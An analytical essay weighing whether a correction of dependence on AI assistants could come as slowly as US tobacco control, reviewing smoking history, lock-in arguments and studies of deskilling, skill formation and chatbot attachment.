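# Whether a correction as slow as tobacco control would come in time for dependence on AI

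## The argument from tobacco and its terms

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write text and computer code, and keep people company. More than a billion people use such assistants, according to estimates cited in *Brainrot* (2026), Chalkidis and Søgaard's review of research on lost skills and addiction. Most of them chose the software and like it, as most smokers chose and liked cigarettes. That makes any harm from either product slow to correct. People who enjoy a product are slower to complain about it than people who live downstream of a chemical spill, so the damage can build up for decades before its victims demand a remedy.

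*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The study looked for chats with "disempowerment potential", in which users might pick up false beliefs or hand their moral judgments and personal decisions to the AI. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations. But among chats that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users who had sent messages that Claude drafted for them later regretted it and came back to say that the words were not really theirs. The study leaves open whether the high ratings show only short-term liking or a lasting human wish to defer.

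Smoking is the best-known harmful pleasure that societies eventually cut back. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence that it causes lung cancer. American cigarette makers responded by paying for research and advertisements that made the evidence look doubtful, and the industry has worked ever since to keep people smoking, according to *Tobacco Industry Tactics*, an online reference page from Tobacco Tactics. The US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964, and in 1998 the largest manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion, according to *Taming Tobacco* (2026), a blog essay about reining in technology companies. Smoking prevalence, the share of adults who currently smoke cigarettes, took about half a century to fall to a fraction of its former level.

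The argument from tobacco is that a correction as slow as tobacco control may come too late for dependence on AI. By the time it came, people and institutions could rely on AI so heavily that adopting the correction would do them too much harm.

### What counts as dependence

People or organisations are dependent on AI if they rely on it and do markedly worse, or suffer distress, without it. One form of dependence is personal attachment, as when a widower talks to a companion chatbot every evening and grieves when the company retires it. Another is deskilling, which means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work. For example, a student who has let a chatbot write every essay cannot draft one in an exam hall. A third is institutional reliance, as when a housing office lets an AI system sort and answer its letters, stops employing clerks who know how to do it,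 and falls weeks behind whenever the system fails.

Deskilling and institutional reliance both grow out of delegation, which means giving an AI system a task or decision that a person would otherwise handle. If the housing office could switch to a rival company's model and carry on, it has only vendor dependence, which ordinary competition can cure. The argument from tobacco is about dependence on AI as such, which the office has if it could lose any one supplier without much trouble but its work would stop if it lost them all.

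Much AI use involves no dependence, such as asking a chatbot for recipes when a cookbook would do just as well. Sharma and colleagues grade reliance on a scale. At the lowest level, a person functions normally without the AI. At the mild level, the person checks it habitually and feels some discomfort, but still functions normally. At the moderate level, the person has difficulty functioning and feels distress when the AI is unavailable, and at the severe level, the person cannot get through the day without it. AI dependence begins at about the moderate level. Sharma and colleagues score emotional attachment separately, because a person can need a tool without being fond of it.

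Attachment is the kind of dependence whose limit is hardest to define. Reliance on factual advice is excessive when the user accepts a wrong answer. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) points out that comfort and company have no such test, because someone would first have to decide how much emotional support from a machine is too much. The paper judges this reliance by its quality rather than its amount, and considers it excessive once it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy.

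Addiction is narrower than dependence. Chalkidis and Søgaard use the psychiatrist Aviel Goodman's definition, under which an addicted person repeatedly fails to control a behaviour and continues it despite serious harm. A dependent person may be in full control and have good reasons. Neither of the two standard diagnostic manuals, the ICD and the DSM, lists an addiction to AI. For *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026) surveyed 119 software practitioners, who mostly described functional dependence. They had built language models into their daily work because the models made them faster. Few described anything like addiction, and those who did mainly meant trouble cutting down, or emotional attachment. The survey was exploratory, so it does not show how common any of this is. It also defines dependence more loosely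 than above, including any tool that has become routine because it is useful. It does distinguish dependence from overreliance, which is trust beyond what the system can do. For example, a programmer may check every line a model writes and still be unable to finish the job without it.

The difference between the terms matters because scales designed to detect addiction can miss dependence. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on AI, yet they did not score as dependent on the existing scales, many of which derive from clinical work on addiction. The young adults described constant use, efficiency and delegation, along with a sense that their own abilities were deteriorating. Milton and colleagues also warn of the opposite error,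 in which researchers apply the symptoms of drug addiction to AI use and make ordinary heavy use look like an illness.

### The five premises

A correction cycle runs from causal evidence of harm through official recognition, advocacy and regulation to a large fall in the harmful behaviour. Correction time is the number of years a cycle takes, and a figure for it means little unless its start and end are stated. The Surgeon General's report came 14 years after Doll and Hill's paper, and the 1998 settlement came 48 years after it, a figure that *Taming Tobacco* rounds down to 40. Both end points are official acts, whereas the cycle as defined here ends with a large fall in smoking.

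Reversal cost is the money, lost output, retraining and time it would take to stop relying on AI for a given function. In the first month with its new system, the housing office could go back to the old way by emailing its clerks. Five years later, it would have to recruit and train staff and deal with a backlog. Lock-in is a state in which people or institutions are unwilling to bear the reversal cost of leaving a practice, even if they would not choose it afresh. Because lock-in depends on willingness as well as reversal cost, a bad enough disaster could in principle end it.

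With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Smoking took about fifty years to correct, counting from the causal evidence of 1950.
2. AI dependence is a harm that will need correcting.
3. Reliance on AI becomes costlier to reverse as it grows, and may pass a point of lock-in.
4. The correction for AI will not run much faster than tobacco's did.
5. Lock-in will come before that correction is complete.

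Therefore a correction on the tobacco pattern would come too late.

The fifth premise compares two dates that the other premises help to supply, though it can look like a restatement of the conclusion. Call the year in which society completes its correction of AI dependence C, and the year of lock-in L. The fifth premise is that L comes before C. The history of smoking, together with the claim that AI will be no quicker, puts C roughly fifty years after good causal evidence appears. The claim about rising reversal costs gives L a date, and the claim that dependence is harmful makes it matter which comes first. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence arrives in 2030. A forty-year correction would end in 2070, and lock-in at any time before that would defeat it. A ten-year correction would end in 2040, leaving far less time for lock-in to happen.

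The example also shows that correction time runs from causal evidence, while reversal starts getting harder when people adopt the technology. Each year the science stays unsettled therefore delays C but not L. Chalkidis and Søgaard give some reason to worry about this delay. In a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025, they found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health, and they suggest that such harms get little attention partly because they are hard to identify early. They add that most existing studies are one-off surveys of what people report about themselves, which cannot easily separate cause from effect.

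Each premise can fail, with different consequences. If fifty years is the wrong measure of how long it took to correct smoking, perhaps because the changes that mattered came much earlier, tobacco is no longer a guide to how long such corrections take. One could still fear lock-in, but would need another precedent, such as leaded petrol, to estimate how slow the remedy will be.

If AI dependence does no harm on balance, there is nothing to correct and lock-in matters little. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation. This is deskilling, but they do not regard it as disempowering, because people did not need the skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. On this view, the housing office is no worse off than any office that would stop working without electricity.

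If reliance on AI does not become harder to reverse over time, a correction could come late and still work. Millions of people died before smoking was brought under control, but the remedy was still effective when it came. A slow correction for AI would likewise allow harm in the meantime without coming too late. De Souza Santos and colleagues, summarising earlier research, describe dependence on technology as usually reversible through deliberate changes of habit. That is evidence against lock-in for an individual programmer, but it is much weaker evidence about a firm whose competitors all use AI, or an office that has let its clerks go.

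Someone who expects the response to AI to be much faster than the response to tobacco can accept the whole history of smoking and still not worry, because that history would no longer be a guide to what happens with AI. Someone else might agree that the correction will be slow but expect lock-in to be even slower. Tobacco control would then be a model to follow, and it would make sense to start the correction and keep going.

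The argument can also fail when every premise looks true, because all five have to hold for the same kind of dependence. Harm is easiest to believe in for personal attachment, where people suffer visibly, while lock-in is easiest to believe in for institutions, which reorganise themselves around a technology and may benefit from it. If the evidence of harm comes from the widower and the evidence of lock-in comes from the housing office, the argument establishes nothing about either of them. One hypothesis, gradual disempowerment, does combine harm and lock-in, at the scale of a whole society. It holds that people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces their participation. Sharma and colleagues describe it as more permanent and more structural than anything they could measure in single conversations.

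### Who compares AI with tobacco, and why

Most writers who compare AI to tobacco make a different argument, about corporate deceit. In *We've been here before!*, the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (2026) argues that AI companies are misleading the public to sell their products, as many industries did before them, and that they probably know it. Her evidence comes largely from those other industries. Philip Morris ran a ten-year "sound science" campaign to stir up controversy about research on environmental toxins. Tobacco companies still publish in journals that try to keep them out, and they have put billions into medical firms, including the maker of an inhaler for people with chronic lung disease. She argues that technology companies likewise fund researchers and institutes, creating conflicts of interest that often go unmentioned.

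Guest concludes from this that rules are hard to enforce even against an industry whose harmfulness nearly everyone accepts, and she thinks the rules for AI are mostly missing. This supports the expectation that a correction for AI will be slow, though it gives no estimate of the delay. Guest also discusses deskilling, separately from tobacco. She quotes Valentina Ponomareva's observation that a cosmonaut who only monitors automatic equipment may lose the skills needed when it breaks down.

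Guest builds on *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, which compares how the big tobacco and technology companies fund universities. The Abdallas chose tobacco because investigators can learn what to look for from its rich literature, and because readers already dislike the idea of cigarette money in science, though they call the analogy imperfect. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, widen the comparison to politics. They list 27 ways in which companies can bend regulation to their own interests, find 249 instances in 100 news articles, and remark that many of the methods mirror those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. They also state that their results cannot show what effect these methods had on regulation.

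Lawyers also use the parallel with tobacco, to establish who can be made to pay. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, treats the US states' suits against tobacco companies in the 1990s as the model for Florida's suit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed on 1 June 2026.

Deceit does affect the timing of a correction, since its purpose is often delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation gains by muddying the evidence, because doubt about the risks postpones action. This is a reason to expect a slow correction, but it does not explain lock-in, which requires no dishonesty. Even if an AI company published every unfavourable finding about its product, the housing office could still use that product to manage without clerks.

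*Taming Tobacco* is unusual in asking how long correction takes. It estimates decades for technology companies, because lawsuits, regulation and public campaigns each failed against tobacco on their own and took a long time to work in combination. Even then, it adds, the result is a settlement rather than a solution. But the essay doesn't say how soon the remedy must work. Tobacco control needed no such deadline, because a smoker who quits after forty years still benefits.

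## How long the correction of smoking took

The correction of smoking took about fifty years if we count from the British and American studies of 1950 to the early 2000s, when the share of American adults who smoked had dropped to half its 1965 level. Other defensible starting and end points give totals between 13 and 85 years.

### From the first studies to the official verdict

Doll and Hill wanted to know why yearly deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales had risen about fifteenfold between 1922 and 1947. Both men smoked, and they first suspected road tar and car exhaust, as Thun recounts in *When truth is unwelcome*. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) compared 709 lung cancer patients in London hospitals with 709 patients of the same sex and similar age who had other diseases. Only 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer (0.3%) had never smoked regularly, against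 27 of the 649 men with other diseases (4.2%). Among the men who smoked, 26.0% of those with lung cancer smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, against 13.5% of those with other diseases.

The interviewers generally knew what each patient was thought to have, which could have influenced the answers they wrote down. Doll and Hill could check this because the interviewers had wrongly believed that 209 patients had lung cancer. Those patients smoked about as much as the other patients without the disease.

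Four months earlier, the Americans Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had published similar results. Doll and Hill report that 1.3% of the 605 men with lung cancer in the American study were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of male hospital patients of the same ages. Thun calculates that smokers' risk was fourteen times that of non-smokers in the British data and nearly seven times in the American data, differences too large to attribute to bias. Nobody calculated these risks in 1950 because statisticians had not yet developed the methods.

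The correction could arguably be measured from an earlier date. Doll and Hill mention a German study of 1939, in which 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men. According to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, German scientists noticed that study and another from 1943, but few people writing in English cited them until much later, partly because of the war. Doll and Hill thought such small studies could not settle the matter.

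Someone who thinks that only the cohort studies established cause would start the count in 1954 instead of 1950. That takes four years off every total. The 1950 studies relied on sick people's accounts of their past, and most researchers found the results provocative rather than conclusive. The next step was the cohort study, in which researchers record who smokes and then wait to see who falls ill. Doll and Hill enrolled 40,701 British doctors. The American Cancer Society followed some 180,000 older men and announced in June 1954 that heavy smokers were dying of lung cancer at 5 to 16 times the rate of similar non-smokers, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014).

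Official recognition also came in steps. In 1959 Surgeon General Leroy Burney called smoking the main cause of the rise in lung cancer. That same year, a group of leading public health scientists reviewed the objections and argued, in effect, that the popularity of cigarettes had raised the standard of proof. They wrote that the evidence would have been "beyond dispute" if it had concerned a new product without hundreds of millions of addicted users and a large industry skilled in persuasion.

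The Surgeon General's report of 1964 contained little that specialists had not already read. It carried weight because of how it was prepared. The government chose a committee that it hoped both sides would regard as unbiased, and the committee drew on about 7,000 articles and set out its criteria for inferring cause. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, smokers in the seven cohort studies the committee examined died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

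### When the correction ended

The next landmark, the Master Settlement Agreement, came in November 1998, 34 years after the report. CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* (1999), a review by the US government's public health agency, summarises the agreement's terms. The companies paid the states to end their lawsuits but admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement set up a foundation to run educational programmes about tobacco but did not require the states to spend any of the settlement money on preventing smoking.

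The 1998 settlement is a poor marker for the end of the correction, because it came in the middle of the decline in smoking. Annual consumption rose from 54 cigarettes a head in 1900 to a peak of 4,345 in 1963, then fell to 2,261 by 1998. It was about 1,200 in 2012, according to the Surgeon General's 2014 history. About two thirds of the fall between 1963 and 2012 had happened by the settlement.

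Another 26 years passed before smoking prevalence dropped below 10%. It was 9.9% in 2024, according to *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults, 2023–2024* (Agaku, 2026), an analysis of the government's national health survey. The three stages since 1950 lasted 14, 34 and 26 years, or 74 in all.

If the correction ended when smoking prevalence had halved from its 1965 level, it ended between these last two landmarks. Half of the 1965 level is 21.2%. *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections* gives 23.2% for 2000, and *Taking Stock of Tobacco Control Program and Policy Science and Impact* gives 16.8% for 2014. A straight line between them crosses 21.2% in about 2004. *State and Sociodemographic Trends* puts the halving in 2000 or earlier because it starts from 56.9% for all adults in 1955. That figure probably covers only men, since 53% of men and about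 a third of women smoked in the mid-1960s.

The totals for three starting points and five end points, in years, are as follows.

| End point | From the German study of 1939 | From the studies of 1950 | From the report of 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in cigarettes per head, 1963 | 24 | 13 | already past |
| Surgeon General's report, 1964 | 25 | 14 | 0 |
| Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | 59 | 48 | 34 |
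| Prevalence at half its 1965 level, about 2004 | 65 | 54 | 40 |
| Prevalence below 10%, 2024 | 85 | 74 | 60 |

The relevant total for AI depends on what the correction has to achieve. If dependence must shrink to a small remnant, the comparable correction of smoking has taken 74 years so far and is not finished. If halving dependence is enough, the comparable figure is 54 years. If dependence only has to stop growing before it reaches lock-in, the figure is the 13 years between the evidence and the peak of smoking in 1963. But that last figure makes the American response look faster than it was, because consumption wavered for several years after the peak and began its steady decline only in the early 1970s.

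Smoking declined at different times in other countries. In Britain, 80% of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*), so the rate more than halved within 55 years. Bui, Kang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Latency period of lung cancer in relation to tobacco smoking in Korea* that smoking among South Korean men kept rising until about 1985, when 68% of them smoked. That was 35 years after Doll and Hill published their paper.

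### How steep the decline was

Measured in percentage points, smoking among American adults has declined at a fairly steady rate since 1965, without the steep fall after decades of delay that people sometimes picture. Prevalence was 42.4% in 1965 and 26.5% in 1992, according to CDC's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults*, and 9.9% in 2024. It fell by 15.9 points in the first 27 years, or about 0.6 points a year, and by 16.6 points in the next 32, or about 0.5 points a year.

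Relative to the share of people still smoking, the decline did speed up. Prevalence fell by about 1.7% of its own level each year before 1992 and by about 3% a year after that. It took roughly 39 years to halve from its 1965 level and only about 20 to halve again. This relative rate would matter to a tobacco company losing customers, but the absolute rate, which never sped up, is the better measure of how many people a correction frees each year.

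A change in the survey accounts for a little of the difference. Until 1992 interviewers asked people whether they smoked now. They then began asking whether people smoked every day, some days or not at all, which picked up occasional smokers who had been answering no. The change raised the 1992 figure from 25.6% to 26.5%. The 1965 figure comes from the old question, so comparing it with 26.5% understates the early decline. On the old question alone, prevalence fell by about 1.9% a year, still well below 3%. The 2024 survey used the new question, so the later rate needs no adjustment.

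The decline was uneven, which neither average shows. Prevalence fell only slightly from 1990 to 1997, from 25.5% to 24.7%. Recently it has dropped quickly, from 10.8% in 2023 to 9.9% in 2024 and 9% in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Stobbe (2026), *America finally crushed smoking*. Each of these surveys has a margin of error of about half a point, so two years of faster decline are weak evidence of a lasting acceleration.

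### What filled the time

Lung cancer appears decades after people start to smoke. Chen (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Lung Cancer Incidence and Tobacco Consumption*, tested different delays between a country's cigarette consumption and its lung cancer rate to find the closest match. The best fit for Canada was 21 years for men and 29 for women. For men it was 17 years in Norway and 13 in Sweden, and for women it was just over 30 in both countries. Such large differences between similar countries suggest that the estimates are rough, and the data were national averages rather than the histories of individual smokers. Bui and colleagues studied individuals and found that Korean men with lung cancer who still smoked had started about 43 years before their diagnosis, compared with 34 years for women.

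Most of this delay came before anyone had good evidence, so it isn't counted in the fifty years. Cigarettes spread from about 1900, and lung cancer was still rare in 1930, when it killed 4.9 of every 100,000 American men. By the time there were enough patients to study, cigarettes had been spreading for half a century. Counted from adoption, when the habit starts becoming harder to reverse, American smoking took about a hundred years to halve. Correcting a harm that appears within months of adoption would not require the first fifty of those years.

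The same delay later made the benefits of quitting hard to see. American lung cancer rates peaked only around 1990, about 25 years after smoking began to fall. In 1990, lung cancer killed 75.6 of every 100,000 men. A politician who voted for restrictions in 1970 could therefore point to few results for most of a career.

Addiction slowed the decline among people who already smoked. In 1995 nearly 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit completely, and 45.8% of daily smokers had stopped for at least a day in the past year, according to CDC's *Cigarette Smoking Among Adults* (1997). The share of adults who smoked was 24.7% in both 1995 and 1997.

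Hymowitz (2012) reports in *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* that more than 80% of adult smokers in the United States say they started in their youth, and that three in four regular smokers in high school have already tried to quit and failed. A country can therefore reduce smoking faster by stopping teenagers from starting than by persuading their parents to quit. In surveys, smoking among Americans aged 18 to 24 fell 87% between 1992 and 2024, from 26.4% to 3.4%, while among those aged 45 to 64 it fell by about half, from 27.3% to 13.3%. A correction that works mainly on the young takes decades to reach the whole population, because it has to wait for older generations to age. Someone who started smoking at 16 in 1964, the year of the Surgeon General's report, was 66 in 2014.

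The tobacco industry began its campaign of doubt within four years of the first studies. In December 1953 the heads of the big American companies met and, with advice from the firm Hill & Knowlton, agreed on a common strategy. They founded a research body, hired a respected scientist to lead it and question the evidence in public, and ran a statement across the country professing concern for public health. Cigarette consumption, which had dipped slightly after the early reports on cancer, then rose sharply.

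The timing fits the idea that the campaign worked but does not prove it. Companies were also selling filter cigarettes to worried smokers, who could feel that switching had dealt with the problem. Later they sold low-tar cigarettes, which many people smoked harder to get the same effect.

Some of the doubt was honest. Comparing patients with controls was so unfamiliar in 1950 that a leading American medical journal hesitated over one such paper and published it only when Wynder and Graham's larger study arrived. Some scientists insisted on a randomised trial, which would have meant assigning people to smoke for decades. Researchers therefore spent part of the 14 years before the Surgeon General's report working out how to show that a habit causes a chronic disease. Those who study new habits now have these methods.

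Doctors were slow to act, even though they had the evidence first and saw the patients. Most of them smoked, and Thun thinks this made them as unreceptive as everyone else. Graham himself was a heavy smoker. He gave up in 1951, the year after his paper, and died of lung cancer in 1957. The American Medical Association decided to drop cigarette advertisements from its journal from January 1954, but largely because drug companies had complained that their own health claims had to pass scrutiny that cigarette makers' claims did not.

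One surgeon's history doesn't give a rate of quitting for the profession. Smoking rates by education are a rough substitute, because better-educated people usually hear of medical findings sooner. Even among Americans with at least 16 years of schooling, 15.5% still smoked in 1992, 42 years after the first studies, compared with 31.0% of those with 12 years. By 2024, 4.2% of people with a bachelor's degree smoked, compared with 13.8% of those with only a high school certificate. Knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap, since educated people also have more money and fewer friends who smoke.

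Legislators were also slow. The ban on broadcast advertising took effect in 1971, seven years after the Surgeon General's report. California started the first statewide programme against smoking in 1988, and in 1999 only 20 states restricted smoking in private workplaces. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009, 59 years after Doll and Hill's paper.

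Yet the slow measures were often effective. CDC's 1999 review estimates that a 10% rise in the price of cigarettes can cut demand by 4%. During the 1990s a national programme paid for campaigns and policy work in a group of states. *Changes in smoking prevalence among U.S. adults by state and region* reports that cigarette consumption fell further in the states that adopted stronger measures, and that prevalence did too, though to a lesser extent. People in states that choose strict policies may already be turning against smoking, so some of that difference may have come about anyway. Still, governments could have raised cigarette taxes in 1965, so they wasted at least part of the fifty years.

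The causes of the delay reinforced one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. For instance, the doubt that the industry spread gave legislators a reason to wait, and weak laws let companies recruit teenagers who then could not quit.

### Smoking without tobacco control

To gauge how long the decline would have taken without campaigns, researchers have estimated how many lives tobacco control has saved. CDC's review estimates that it prevented about 1.6 million deaths between 1964 and 1992. *Taking Stock* reports 8 million premature deaths prevented between 1964 and 2012. The methods may differ, but one would expect a steep rise because the benefits of quitting arrive decades late. van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012), in *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, simulated the American population and attributed up to 14% of the gain in life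 expectancy since 1960 to tobacco control.

Estimates of the lives saved by tobacco control depend on a guess about how much people would have smoked without it, and they don't show how many years sooner smoking declined. They do imply that the decline would have been slower without intervention. The correction took fifty years with the help of lawsuits, taxes and public campaigns, though a similar correction could take less time.

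### An unfinished correction

About 25 million American adults still smoke cigarettes. By Agaku's figures, 47.7 million adults, or 18.8%, use some tobacco product when cigars, e-cigarettes and smokeless tobacco are included. Among people aged 18 to 24, 14.8% use e-cigarettes, more than four times as many as smoke cigarettes. If e-cigarettes turn out to do much less damage, replacing cigarettes with them is a gain for health, but it leaves many of these young people using nicotine.

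The number of smokers worldwide rose from 0.99 billion in 1990 to 1.14 billion in 2019, mainly because the population grew. The proportion of people who smoke fell over the same period, by 27.5% among men and 37.7% among women. Whether this counts as a correction depends on which of the two measures is used. Toporcov and Wünsch Filho (2018), in *Epidemiological science and cancer control*, say that measures recommended by the World Health Organization protect two thirds of the world's people, which leaves more than two billion unprotected.

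Progress can also stop, as it did in the 1990s, when adult smoking held steady and the share of American high school seniors who had smoked in the past month rose from roughly 30% in earlier years to 36.5% by 1997. The CDC suggested that cheap brands and the $4.6 billion that tobacco companies spent on advertising and promotion in 1991 might explain why smoking among young adults had stopped falling.

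The US government closed CDC's Office on Smoking and Health in 2025, according to *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Rate Falls to Historic Low* (2026), a statement by Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that opposes the cuts. The group says the office had supported state programmes and run national advertising campaigns. Its president cites estimates that one of the lost campaigns, in which former smokers described their illnesses, had helped more than a million people to quit. The office had also coordinated federal reports on how many adults smoke. Agaku writes that these reports have been interrupted, and he calculated the 2024 figure himself from the survey data.

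Smoking among adults kept falling in the year of the cuts. But if the cuts do harm, much of the harm will come through teenagers who start smoking, and a survey of adults will not count them until they turn 18.

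## Whether AI dependence is a harm comparable to smoking

Nobody has yet linked AI dependence to a harm as definite as lung cancer. The best-supported finding is that people learn less from a task when they let AI do it for them. Evidence that experienced workers lose skills by relying on AI is limited and conflicting. People do become attached to chatbots and let them make personal decisions, but researchers have measured this attachment and deference better than any resulting harm.

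### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence that AI erodes an established skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres carried out without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The margin of error around this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

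Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods at centres that were taking part in a randomised trial, which switched the AI on or off according to the date. The comparison itself was not randomised, although some accounts, including Chalkidis and Søgaard's, give the impression that it was. Anything else that changed that winter could therefore explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second.

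The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days when the AI was on, which was also a lower rate than before the AI arrived. Busier clinics or different patients would produce a fall on both kinds of day. Deskilling would too, if the doctors had become less watchful in general and the AI only partly made up for it. The study cannot separate these explanations. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, suggested that doctors might be moving their attention to other parts of the job. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed proper trials.

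A better test of dependence is to take the AI away permanently. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

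| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a change in the odds of finding a polyp ranging from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish doctors' odds fell by 31%, which is outside that range, but the two studies counted different growths.

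The Norwegian study has weaknesses that could hide a loss of skill. All the doctors went through the stages in the same order, and the less experienced ones had about 17 more months of practice by the last stage than in the first. Three of them carried out 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was withdrawn. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention, which would have made them less likely to lose skill.

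Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results are consistent. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their lapse may have been temporary, and doctors who stop using AI altogether may recover. A temporary loss would be much less serious than the damage from smoking, and easy to reverse. There is little other evidence in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

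### Failing to learn one

The evidence is better for skills people are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes these from skills they already have, and notes that professionals become learners again whenever they use unfamiliar tools.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks that required a code library new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to the news site PPC Land, so the 17% drop that Shen and Tamkin report is in percentage points. In relative terms, the AI users scored about a quarter lower. The AI users also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Both researchers had ties to Anthropic, which sells AI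 for programming, so the result went against the company's commercial interest.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the users into six groups by how they used the AI. In three groups, people worked to understand the code, for example by asking for explanations, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, averages ranged from 24% to 39%. Each average comes from only a few people. Participants also chose how to use the AI, so the high scorers may have asked better questions because they were keener to learn.

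Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a similar experiment on school mathematics in 2025. As *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises it, high-school students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse in a later test without AI than students who had never had it. An AI tutor designed to guide students through the work largely removed the harm.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three studies, gave a random half or so of each group an AI assistant that already had the answers, and removed it without warning before the last three questions. In the first study, on fractions, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of those questions, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. But the researchers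 had excluded anyone who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. When they repeated the study with an ability test beforehand, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In the third study, on reading comprehension, the scores were 76% for people who had lost the AI and 89% for those who had never had it.

People who had lost the AI also skipped more questions, although in the second study this difference could easily have been due to chance. Participants earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so some may have skipped questions out of annoyance at losing the tool. Those who never had the AI had also just practised on about a dozen similar problems, so the gap in scores may reflect missed practice rather than lost ability. Missing a quarter of an hour of practice is trivial, though missing it for years would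 still be a harm.

It is unknown whether the effect adds up over years. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they cannot tell whether it lasts for hours or days. They cite one randomised trial of university coursework, by André Barcaui, that found lasting deficits. *Epistemic Transfer* describes a study of several weeks by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy straight after using AI declined from week to week, but the study had no comparison group without AI. Another study, by Karny and colleagues, found no later loss of skill.

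Other evidence also suggests harm, but it is weaker. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. People who struggle are more likely to ask for help, so the help may not have caused the difference. Michael Gerlich's survey of more than 600 people, which Chalkidis and Søgaard cite, has the same problem. It found that those who depended more on AI were weaker at critical thinking.

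### Attachment

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open conversations. By the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start of the study.

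Participants chose how long to talk, however, so the random assignment does not show that longer use made them lonelier. People having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. The study also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly on average, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants used the chatbot for only about five minutes a day on average, and after the first week their emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Most had never used a companion chatbot, so the study provides little evidence about the people who are most attached.

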